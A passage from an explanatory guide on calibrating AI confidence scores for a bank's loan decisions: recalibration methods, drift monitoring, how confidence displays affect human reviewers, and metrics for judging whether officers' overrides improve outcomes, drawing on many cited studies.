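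On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a public leaderboard for a very hard academic test, the leading model's calibration has improved but is still poor. In August 2025, the leader on an earlier version of the page, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, answered 25.3% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50 points. On a version updated in September 2026, the leader answered 54.8% correctly and had an error of 39. (This measure squares the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more.) The runner-up on the newer list answered 46.5% correctly with an error of only 20, so the most accurate model may not be the best one for routing cases. The test includes only questions that several earlier models got wrong, so these errors probably overstate what a bank would see on routine files.

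The accuracy of stated uncertainty varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and reported Brier scores from 0.103 to 0.367 (lower is better). Guessing at random among four options and always reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was newer than several models that beat it, including Google's previous generation, so an upgrade can make calibration worse.

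Ranges have the same problem. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to estimate quantities to the nearest power of ten. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when asked for 90% certainty and 64% when asked for 99%. Correcting the ranges with conformal prediction, using 500 held-out questions, brought coverage close to the target. These models are now old, but the correction doesn't depend on the model.

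Some systems also expose the probabilities that a language model assigns internally to each possible next word. Researchers disagree about whether these are better than the number the model writes. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that, on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, the internal probabilities were the best calibrated of four signals and the written numbers the worst. Michael and colleagues found the written numbers slightly better for three models, although those models had reasoned aloud first, which distorts the internal probabilities. Tests should therefore check the signal that officers will see. They should also be run in the customers' languages, because Terranova and colleagues found that calibration was better in English than in the other six.

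#### Confidence in words

Verbal hedges can be tested too, by treating each phrase as a row in the reliability table, but the results so far are poor. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. Answers with a hedge such as "I think" were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% of answers without one. A hedge therefore does indicate a higher risk of error, but the lack of one is weak evidence that an answer is right, since 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge.

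A phrase such as "likely" can also mean different things on different kinds of task. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated the confidence behind each phrase from how often a model's repeated answers agreed, then used those estimates to predict the model's confidence in new answers. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on the same kind of task and 0.26 on a different kind. A bank that works out what "likely" means for mortgages therefore can't assume it means the same for business loans.

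Using a language model to put another system's probabilities into words adds another source of error. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models simulated predictions and a fixed set of phrases. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but their phrases did not reliably get stronger as the numbers rose. Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4. A fixed table that converts each range of probabilities into a phrase would avoid the problem.

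### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects the system's scores without changing the system itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists histogram binning, Platt scaling and temperature scaling as standard methods.

Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed accuracy of its group, so the bank's "90%" becomes "82%". Agarwal and colleagues did this with GPT-4o's scores before their fact-checking experiment. Histogram binning needs many cases in every group.

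Platt scaling fits a smooth curve and needs fewer cases. It converts the score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies by a slope b, adds an intercept a, and converts the result back to a probability. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the bank's scores of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% become 61%, 67%, 74% and 82%, close to the observed 61%, 68%, 76% and 82%. A slope below 1 indicates that the system's scores are too extreme.

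Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, which changes only the slope. No single number fits the bank's table, because a temperature of 1.45 would correct 90% to 82% but would also cut 80% to 72%, which is too low.

Whichever method it uses, the bank should fit the correction on one batch of cases and test it on another. It must then apply its thresholds to the corrected scores. If it automates decisions at 85% and above, the cases that used to show 90% now fall below the threshold and go back to officers. Platt and temperature scaling with a positive slope keep cases in the same order, so they can't make the system better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

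Sometimes only a model's intercept, which sets the baseline risk, needs changing. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive-care records from 2010 to 2020, separates level drift, in which all the risks become too high or too low, from structural drift, in which the factors behind them change in importance. Many individual risk factors shifted over the decade, but a model fitted to earlier patients mostly showed level drift, overpredicting deaths in the final period. Re-estimating the intercept corrects level drift, but structural drift requires a new model.

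### A monitoring routine

A well-calibrated model can become poorly calibrated over time. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* gives the example of EuroSCORE, a model of risk in heart surgery that quickly became outdated as patients' results improved. Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. If loan officers offer easier terms to applicants with risky scores, fewer of those applicants will default than the scores predicted.

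The bank should check calibration on a schedule and correct it only when a check fails. In a simulation in which nothing had changed, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updating left calibration further from its target than doing nothing, presumably because the updates followed noise. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared policies over nine yearly periods. Recalibrating every year reduced average ECE but made ECE vary more from year to year. ECE was steadier when a policy acted only on signs of drift.

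For each case, the bank needs to log the score the officer saw, the raw score behind it, the recommendation, the date, the type of loan and applicant, and the version of the model and its instructions. It should later add the outcome and the date it arrived. Without version numbers, nobody can distinguish the effects of a software update from those of a change in the applicants. The bank should log automated decisions too.

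The number of cases the bank needs depends on the smallest gap between stated and actual rates that matters. In a group where the AI stated 90%, the bank needs about 85 cases with known outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, about 315 for 5 points, and about 1,850 for 2 points. Those cases must all come from that one group, so a small lender may have to check yearly or use fewer, broader groups.

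Monthly or quarterly checks suit most large lenders, with an extra one before any new version goes live. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) reports that ten looks at accumulating data, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, raised the overall rate to 21%. Using 0.5% for each look cut it to 3%. If each quarter's data are tested separately at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten quarters is 40%. Where outcomes arrive quickly, a control chart can add up small deviations case by case, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes. Gradual changes still take time to detect. One continuous monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) caught 96.2% of slowly growing drifts, after an average of 1,919 cases.

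**When to recalibrate.** A large enough sample will reveal gaps between stated and actual accuracy that are too small to matter, so the trigger should depend on both the size of the gap and the evidence that it is real. The bank might act when a gap exceeds 3 points and is unlikely to be due to chance, or when a smaller gap would move cases across the threshold for automation. It should write this rule down in advance so that nobody can explain away a bad quarter. Until the correction is ready, the bank should send the affected cases to officers. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) recommends trying recalibration before retraining, which is more expensive.

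*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients in New York City hospitals during the first waves, when treatments and patients were changing fast. The models checked their calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, repeated the check after every 500 new patients, and updated when the error passed a threshold. They stayed calibrated through later waves and always outperformed their original versions. But the outcome was survival after 28 days, so the hospitals knew within a month whether a prediction was right.

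#### When outcomes arrive late or never

Loan outcomes arrive late, and those of declined applicants never arrive, which a later section covers. If the bank checks only loans that have already settled, it will overestimate the default rate, because an early default is known within months but full repayment is known only at the end. A fairer check compares loans at the same age. If 2% of earlier loans with a given score had missed a payment by month six, the bank can check whether this spring's loans with that score have a similar rate at month six.

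Vendors also offer monitors that don't require outcome data. Many lenders use the population stability index, which measures how far the mix of applicants has moved from a reference period. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives 0.2 as the usual threshold for a significant shift. The index won't change if the same kinds of applicants start to default more often because interest rates have risen. Another method estimates accuracy from the system's own confidence scores. This is circular because it assumes the calibration that the bank wants to check, and according to the same paper, it typically overestimates performance once calibration drifts.

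*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation of a mental-health classifier in which the share of positive predictions that were right fell from 78% to below 70%. None of the monitors that did not use outcomes gave a reliable signal of the decline. A monitor that used outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began if the outcomes arrived immediately, and several steps later if they took a week. With realistic delays of months or years, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

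The bank can instead extend its random sample of automated decisions to cases at every score, and have experienced officers investigate them in depth without seeing the recommendation or score. Their judgement is an imperfect substitute for repayment data, but it is available within weeks and doesn't depend on the system. If the bank can't afford even these investigations, it has no evidence that "90%" means 90%, and should neither automate decisions based on the score nor show it to officers as a probability.

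## Showing uncertainty to the people who decide

Even if the bank has corrected its scores, so that recommendations marked "76%" are right about 76% of the time, officers who see them may decide no better. The scores are meant to help officers accept more of the right recommendations and reject more of the wrong ones, but officers may instead become more trusting, or more suspicious, of everything the system recommends. The bank can distinguish these outcomes only by measuring acceptance rates separately for right and wrong recommendations. If showing the scores lowers both rates by ten percentage points, officers have become warier but no better at spotting errors.

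### Do people follow the score?

In an early, often-cited experiment, people followed an AI's confidence score without becoming more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online participants to predict from profiles whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. Participants made a prediction, received some form of AI help and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Some saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it would be right about similar people.

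Participants who didn't see the AI's confidence score switched to its answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw the score switched more often when it was above 80%, as they should, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Participants mostly agreed with the AI already when its confidence was high. They also found the low-confidence cases hard, so their own answers to those were no better than the AI's. Distrusting a doubtful recommendation helps only if the reviewer has a better answer. The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a small gain.

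A larger experiment did find a gain. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) gave 272 people a similar task with an AI that was right 80% of the time. People without AI help scored 78.0%, those who saw only its recommendations scored 79.0%, and those who also saw its confidence scored 82.5%. The researchers had chosen the AI's errors so that half came with low confidence and half with high confidence. People who saw the AI's confidence followed fewer of the low-confidence errors but more of the high-confidence ones than people who saw only its recommendations. The benefit therefore depends on how many of a system's errors come with high confidence. In the bank's reliability table, 90 of the 384 wrong recommendations were in the most confident group.

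People don't always defer to a confident AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 participants to judge whether written statements, such as accounts of car accidents, were true. A fictitious AI lie detector scored each statement from −50 (deceptive) to 50 (truthful). The more confident the detector was, the further participants moved from its score, especially when it indicated a lie. Part of this may be an artefact, since a participant who rated every statement near zero would deviate most from the extreme scores, but that doesn't explain why the effect was larger for lies. The researchers suggest that people assume honesty by default and that accusing someone has negative social consequences. Bank staff who review fraud alerts might show the same reluctance.

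Explaining the AI's uncertainty may not add much beyond the score itself. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict and no explanation. The groups did not differ in their confidence in their own decisions or in how much they said they relied on the AI.

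### When the score is wrong

Miscalibrated confidence scores make an AI's suggestions less helpful, and most people don't notice the miscalibration. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI was always 70% accurate, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Its suggestions raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the scores were calibrated, 7.2 points when they were too high and 6.5 points when they were too low. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised the problem.

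The researchers then repeated the experiment with 126 people, telling them about any miscalibration and giving them feedback on their answers during practice. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI followed fewer of its wrong suggestions but also rejected more of its right ones, and their results did not significantly improve. A bank that knows its scores are too high should therefore correct them rather than rely on a warning on the screen.

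Even correct scores may not have the intended effect, because people misread probabilities. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes people as treating high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, used its standard formula for the perceived probability:

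w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, an estimate for people in the US, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. The researchers compensated by adjusting the displayed figures, so a true probability of about 79% would appear as roughly 90%. They tested this with forecasts of rain and of loan repayment. Calibration combined with the adjustment brought people's decisions closer to the AI's predictions, but calibration alone did not.

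This only weakly supports adjusting the figure officers see. A closer match between decisions and predictions shows that people followed the system more, but not that they followed it at the right times. The adjusted figure is also deliberately miscalibrated. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers calculated that exaggerated scores would stop helping once people learned to discount them.

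People seem to learn from a system's record. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) compared the effects of a model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy and its confidence in each prediction. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), the study found that stated confidence affected whether people believed an answer was correct, but observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. Nizri and colleagues describe the effect of confidence on trust as minimal. An officer who has just seen several confident recommendations fail may therefore doubt the next one, even if the confidence scores are accurate over thousands of cases.

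People can quickly learn to interpret an AI's miscalibrated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge in 50 rounds whether an AI was right, with its confidence as the only useful clue. Participants were shown the correct answer after every round. Their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten with an overconfident AI, and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. The researchers modelled this learning as a mental version of Platt scaling, in which the error in each judgement adjusts the intercept and slope a person uses to convert the AI's stated confidence into a probability that it is right.

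Participants initially assumed, on average, that an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time (an intercept of 0.60). When the researchers reversed the scores for one group, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy, 44% of participants in that group never learned to use the scores well.

These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose participants mostly failed to notice miscalibration. Feedback probably explains the difference. It was immediate in the 50-round experiment, and the scores were so informative that someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. A loan officer gets noisier scores and may wait years for an outcome, so the bank can't expect its officers to correct the scores in their heads.

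### The radiology experiment

Most of these participants were amateurs, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied 227 professional radiologists, about 60% of whom had used AI tools before. They read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospital, along with the AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists read the same X-ray under all four arrangements, at least two weeks apart. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

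The AI, which used only the image, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve. Clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4.0%, which suggests that radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks.

The average hid gains and losses. Seeing the AI's probabilities helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It hurt when the AI was uncertain, and when the radiologist had been confident that the condition was absent. More information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly, so the researchers looked for the mistakes that could explain the losses. In simplified form, their model is:

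log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own information)

A perfect reasoner weights the AI's information (b) and their own (d) equally, with b = d = 1, and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information (b < d). By itself, this mistake can't make anyone worse off, because they still move in the right direction, but not far enough. The harm arose because the radiologists also treated the AI's probability as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same image.

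Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 40% probability of having it. On its own, that is evidence for the condition, since it raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:3. But suppose the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI typically gives images with such a shadow 70% when the condition is present and 40% when it is absent. The 40% is then evidence against the condition, and a radiologist who treats it as independent of the shadow will raise their estimate when they should lower it. A loan officer makes a related mistake by marking an applicant down for a short credit history and again for a low score that already reflects it.

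Telling people what the AI uses doesn't prevent this. The radiologists knew that the AI worked only from the X-ray, and they had studied 50 examples of its output. The potential gain from combining the AI's probability with a radiologist's own estimate was also modest. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination would outperform 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. The AI was an academic model from 2019, so a better one would change these figures, but the radiologists' two mistakes don't depend on its quality.

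### Hedges in words

People respond strongly to verbal hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when only its introductory phrase changed. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be noise. Even so, the choice between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may matter more than a writer would expect.

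Whether hedges help depends on where they appear. Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded exchanges to 210 people. In each exchange, a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 selected and placed one. The AI chose the right piece only 36% of the time. Participants rated the AI's choices and said whether they would accept them.

| What participants saw | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
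| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the puzzle board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

The well-targeted hedges in the third row worked almost as well as seeing the board. But the researchers had placed them using the correct answers, which a real system doesn't have. In the fourth row, the realistic version, 29 of the 42 hedged choices (69%) were wrong, barely more than the 64% of all choices that were wrong. When a right choice carried a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance much more for right choices than for wrong ones, although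 the differences could be due to chance.

The description cut acceptance of wrong choices by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones, even though it contained no statement of uncertainty. It gave people something to compare with the original request. A bank could do the same by displaying the income, debts and payment history that its software used, so that an officer can spot a wrong figure. The participants judged recordings and their answers had no consequences, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real work.

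### Choosing a format

The formats suit different decisions:

| Format | Example | Suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | "Right about 76 times in 100" | Calibrated scores that vary widely between cases | Can look more precise than the evidence behind it |
| Category | "Medium confidence" | Quick sorting, or too few past cases to support exact figures | Hides differences within a category |
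| Interval | "$260,000 to $340,000" | Prices, doses and other amounts | Can have poor coverage for some kinds of case |
| Set of options | "Eczema, psoriasis or ringworm" | Choices among several answers | Doesn't show which option is most likely |
| Words | "Probably" | Conversation, with a fixed meaning for each phrase | Readers interpret the same phrase differently |

No format for showing uncertainty works best in every setting. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats on two tasks, with 20 people in each group and an AI that was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5% of its errors, while those who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2%. The differences between formats were not statistically significant.

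On logic questions from a law school admission test, the explanations did far better:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

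Agreement with right answers fell by as much as correction of wrong ones rose, so the probabilities seem to have made people warier in general. The explanations probably succeeded because a reader can check a logical argument against the question, which is much harder to do with a verbal account of a visual pattern. But people still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can mislead, as the citations did in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. An explanation should therefore point to evidence that the reviewer can check.

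For a choice between two options, such as approving or declining a loan, a number is a good default for showing uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues stated the number as a frequency because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Another option is to show the system's accuracy on similar past cases. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, people who saw that figure scored 81.5%, close to the 82.5% of those who saw the confidence score. A loan officer can also explain to a customer what the figure means.

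Categories are less detailed than exact probabilities, but this may matter little, since a three-level signal did as well as the exact probability in the fact-checking experiment. A bank that uses "low", "medium" and "high" should show the observed accuracy of each level, because officers will otherwise guess it. An officer could reasonably take "high" to mean 99% when the software team means 82%.

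A prediction interval is the natural choice when the decision depends on an amount. If a house secures a $250,000 loan, an officer needs to know how low the sale price might plausibly be, and "82% confident" doesn't give that figure. The screen should include the interval's stated frequency ("nine in ten houses sell within their range"). Experiments on choices between categories offer little guidance on how well officers would use an interval.

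Showing people a set of options has some direct support. In a preregistered randomised trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow longer when the system is less certain, than with fixed-size sets of the same coverage. This shows that varying the length helps, but not that a set is better than a list of calibrated probabilities.

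*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. A physician who sees "eczema, psoriasis or ringworm" doesn't know which of the three is most likely, or how much weight to give their own suspicion of a fourth diagnosis. Adding a probability to each option would help the physician rank the three, if the probabilities are calibrated.

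Words such as "likely" are the hardest uncertainty format to justify for routine decisions. If a system has to use them, it should show the number beside each phrase.

### Testing whether reviewers use the score

An organisation can use its own records to check whether reviewers use the score they are shown. It groups past recommendations by that score and compares the share that reviewers overrode in each group. If reviewers use the score, they should override low-confidence recommendations more often than high-confidence ones.

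Suppose the bank applies this to 1,500 recommendations for which it later learned the right answer. Its officers overrode 254 of them. The last two columns show what would have happened if the officers had picked the cases to override at random within each group.

| Score shown | Cases | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Override rate | Errors corrected | Right decisions lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
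| 61% | 200 | 78 | 80 | 40% | 31 | 49 |
| 68% | 300 | 96 | 84 | 28% | 27 | 57 |
| 76% | 500 | 120 | 70 | 14% | 17 | 53 |
| 82% | 500 | 90 | 20 | 4% | 4 | 16 |

The override rate falls from 40% to 4%. If overrides had nothing to do with the score, the rate would be about 17% in every row. The 36-point gap is about ten times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The test is much weaker for a single officer. With 50 cases each in the top and bottom groups and an override rate of 17%, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points.

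An override rate that stays flat across confidence scores warrants investigation, but it doesn't prove that officers are careless. They may not notice the score, or they may have learned that it is unreliable. If software already decides the most confident cases, the remaining scores may be too similar for the override rate to vary visibly. A flat rate close to zero is more worrying, because rubber-stamping would produce it. A rate that rises with confidence may reflect the kind of resistance that Loconte and colleagues found.

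Officers' agreement with the AI can also rise steeply with its confidence score when nobody reads the score, because applications that are hard for the software often look doubtful to officers too. The bank can test for this by hiding the score, but not the recommendation, in a random share of cases. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison and found that agreement depended more strongly on the AI's confidence when people could see the score. If the bank finds no such difference, its officers are probably responding to the difficulty of the application.

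Even officers who do use the score may be overriding the wrong cases. They can see from the score which group is less reliable, but not which recommendations within it are wrong. Most recommendations in the 61% group are right, so an officer who overrides them at random loses more right decisions than they gain. Across the whole table, choosing overrides at random within each group would correct 79 errors but lose 175 right decisions, lowering the bank's accuracy from 74.4% to 68.0%. With the same override rates, accuracy would rise to about 83% if three-quarters of the overrides in each group were correct.

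A clinical study illustrates how little we can learn from override rates. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that its framework cut the override rate for AI diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29%. The rate was 99.3% when the AI's confidence was 70–79%, 48.1% at 80–89% and 1.7% at 90–99%. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 390 of 2,298 cases, which would be 17%, but its other totals imply about 40 cases, or 1.7%.) The paper presents this as evidence that confidence and transparency can make clinicians more willing to accept AI diagnoses.

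No clinician accepted or rejected anything in the study. The researchers had a language model, Qwen 2.5, diagnose 6,689 past cases of cardiovascular disease from hospital records. A formula then decided whether each diagnosis counted as overridden. When the model rated its own reasoning as highly transparent, the formula was:

score = 0.50 × confidence + 0.30 × similarity + 0.20 × length

Confidence came from the model, on a scale from 0.5 to 1. Similarity measured how closely the diagnosis matched the one in the patient's records, and diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters got full marks for length. A score below 0.55 counted as an override. The weights and the threshold differed at lower levels of transparency.

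Confidence is part of the score, so higher confidence automatically leads to fewer "overrides". A diagnosis with full marks for confidence and length scores 0.73 even if its similarity to the recorded diagnosis is only 0.10, so the formula accepts it. The formula also requires the recorded diagnosis, which a clinician wouldn't have when deciding whether to trust the AI. The override rate fell from 87.64% to 33.29% after adjustments to the system, including its thresholds. Setting every threshold to zero would have reduced the rate to 0% without changing any diagnoses.

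The same fall among real clinicians would still be ambiguous, since either a better AI or less careful clinicians could cause it. Yu and colleagues plan to compare their framework's decisions with those of physicians, but agreement would not show which diagnoses were right.

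## Measuring whether overrides improve decisions

Overriding a yes-or-no recommendation improves the decision if the recommendation was wrong and harms it if the recommendation was right. The override rate counts both kinds of override together. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ten recommendations, seven of them right. A reviewer who overrides three could be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% accurate, depending on how many of those three were wrong.

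The override rate limits how accurate a reviewer can be. If an AI is right 92% of the time, a reviewer who overrides more than 16% of its recommendations can't be more accurate than the AI. Even if the overrides catch all of the AI's errors, which make up 8% of cases, the rest reverse correct recommendations in more than 8% of all cases. A reviewer who overrides less than 16% may do better or worse than the AI.

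### Precision, catch rate and net gain

Suppose two of the bank's officers each review 1,000 applications, and someone later establishes the right answer to every one. The AI is wrong in 80 of each officer's cases.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 30 | 24 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 30 | 6 |
| Override precision | 50% | 80% |
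| Catch rate | 37.5% | 30% |
| Harmful-override rate | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Net gain over the AI alone | 0 | 18 |
| Final accuracy | 92.0% | 93.8% |

Override precision is the share of overrides that made the decision better, which for A is 30 of 60. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, or 30 of 80. The harmful-override rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides, or 30 of 920. The net gain is the number of decisions improved minus the number harmed:

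net gain = overrides × (2 × precision − 1)

For B, this is 30 × (1.6 − 1), or 18 decisions.

A catches more errors than B but adds nothing to the AI's accuracy, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by more than eleven to one. A's overrides are still far better than random. Sixty random overrides would have caught about 5 errors and reversed 55 right recommendations, cutting accuracy to 87%. Some other reviewers do no better than chance. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. Participants accepted 86% to 88% of its recommendations and finished at about 61% accuracy, roughly what random overrides would have produced.

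Precision and the catch rate are both misleading alone, because a reviewer can reach 100% precision by overriding a single glaring error and a 100% catch rate by overriding everything. The bank can calculate precision by checking only A's overrides, but to calculate the catch rate, it must also find the 50 errors among A's 940 acceptances or test A with planted errors.

The 50% break-even point for precision assumes that both kinds of error are equally costly. Otherwise, an override pays on average when precision exceeds

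loss from a wrong override / (loss from a wrong override + gain from a right one)

In the earlier example, a default costs the bank $9,000 and turning away a good customer costs $1,000. An officer who declines an applicant the AI would approve saves $9,000 if right and loses $1,000 if wrong, so these overrides break even at a precision of 10%. For an officer who approves an applicant the AI would decline, the amounts are reversed and the break-even precision is 90%. At A's precision of 50%, the bank would gain an average of $4,000 per override when A declines applicants and lose the same amount when A approves them, so it should calculate precision separately for each type of override.

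### Separating skill from readiness to override

A person overseeing an AI could improve by getting better at recognising wrong recommendations or by overriding less often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

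Signal detection theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the recommendation is wrong. The amount follows one bell curve when the recommendation is right and another, centred higher, when it is wrong. The curves overlap, so the reviewer sets a threshold and overrides when the evidence exceeds it. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures the reviewer's ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The criterion, c, measures how high the threshold is.

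d′ = z(catch rate) − z(harmful-override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(harmful-override rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is 1.96. For A, the two z values are −0.32 and −1.84, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of 1.1. For B, they are −0.52 and −2.48, which gives a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of 1.5. B is better at telling good recommendations from bad (higher d′) and more reluctant to override (higher c). A d′ of zero would mean the reviewer's overrides were unrelated to whether the AI was wrong.

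The model also predicts the best threshold for each reviewer. A's would produce about 24 overrides and a net gain of 8, and B's about 43 overrides and a net gain of 20. A should therefore override less often and B slightly more often, and telling the whole team to "challenge the system more" would make A's results worse. Even at the best threshold, A's net gain would be smaller than B's is now.

A new display can move people's thresholds without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a theme. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Their accuracy and their d′ for detecting themes did not differ significantly from those of people without AI, but their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower, depending on the display, meaning that they needed less evidence to say a theme was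 present. In fraud detection, a shift like this would mean more accusations against innocent customers. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but no difference in criterion.

Explanations can have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding them raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the catch rate was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, and their effect on how often people agreed with the AI did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. People seem to have followed the AI more without getting better at recognising its errors.

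Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated both quantities for ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4. A's 1.5 isn't comparable because it includes cases where A agreed with the AI from the start. Berger and colleagues count following right advice as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

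The best remedy varied between the datasets. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 87% of the time, so taking its advice more often would have helped a great deal. In judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Changing how readily they took the AI's advice on this task would have helped little unless they also became much better at telling good advice from bad.

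### Recording a first answer

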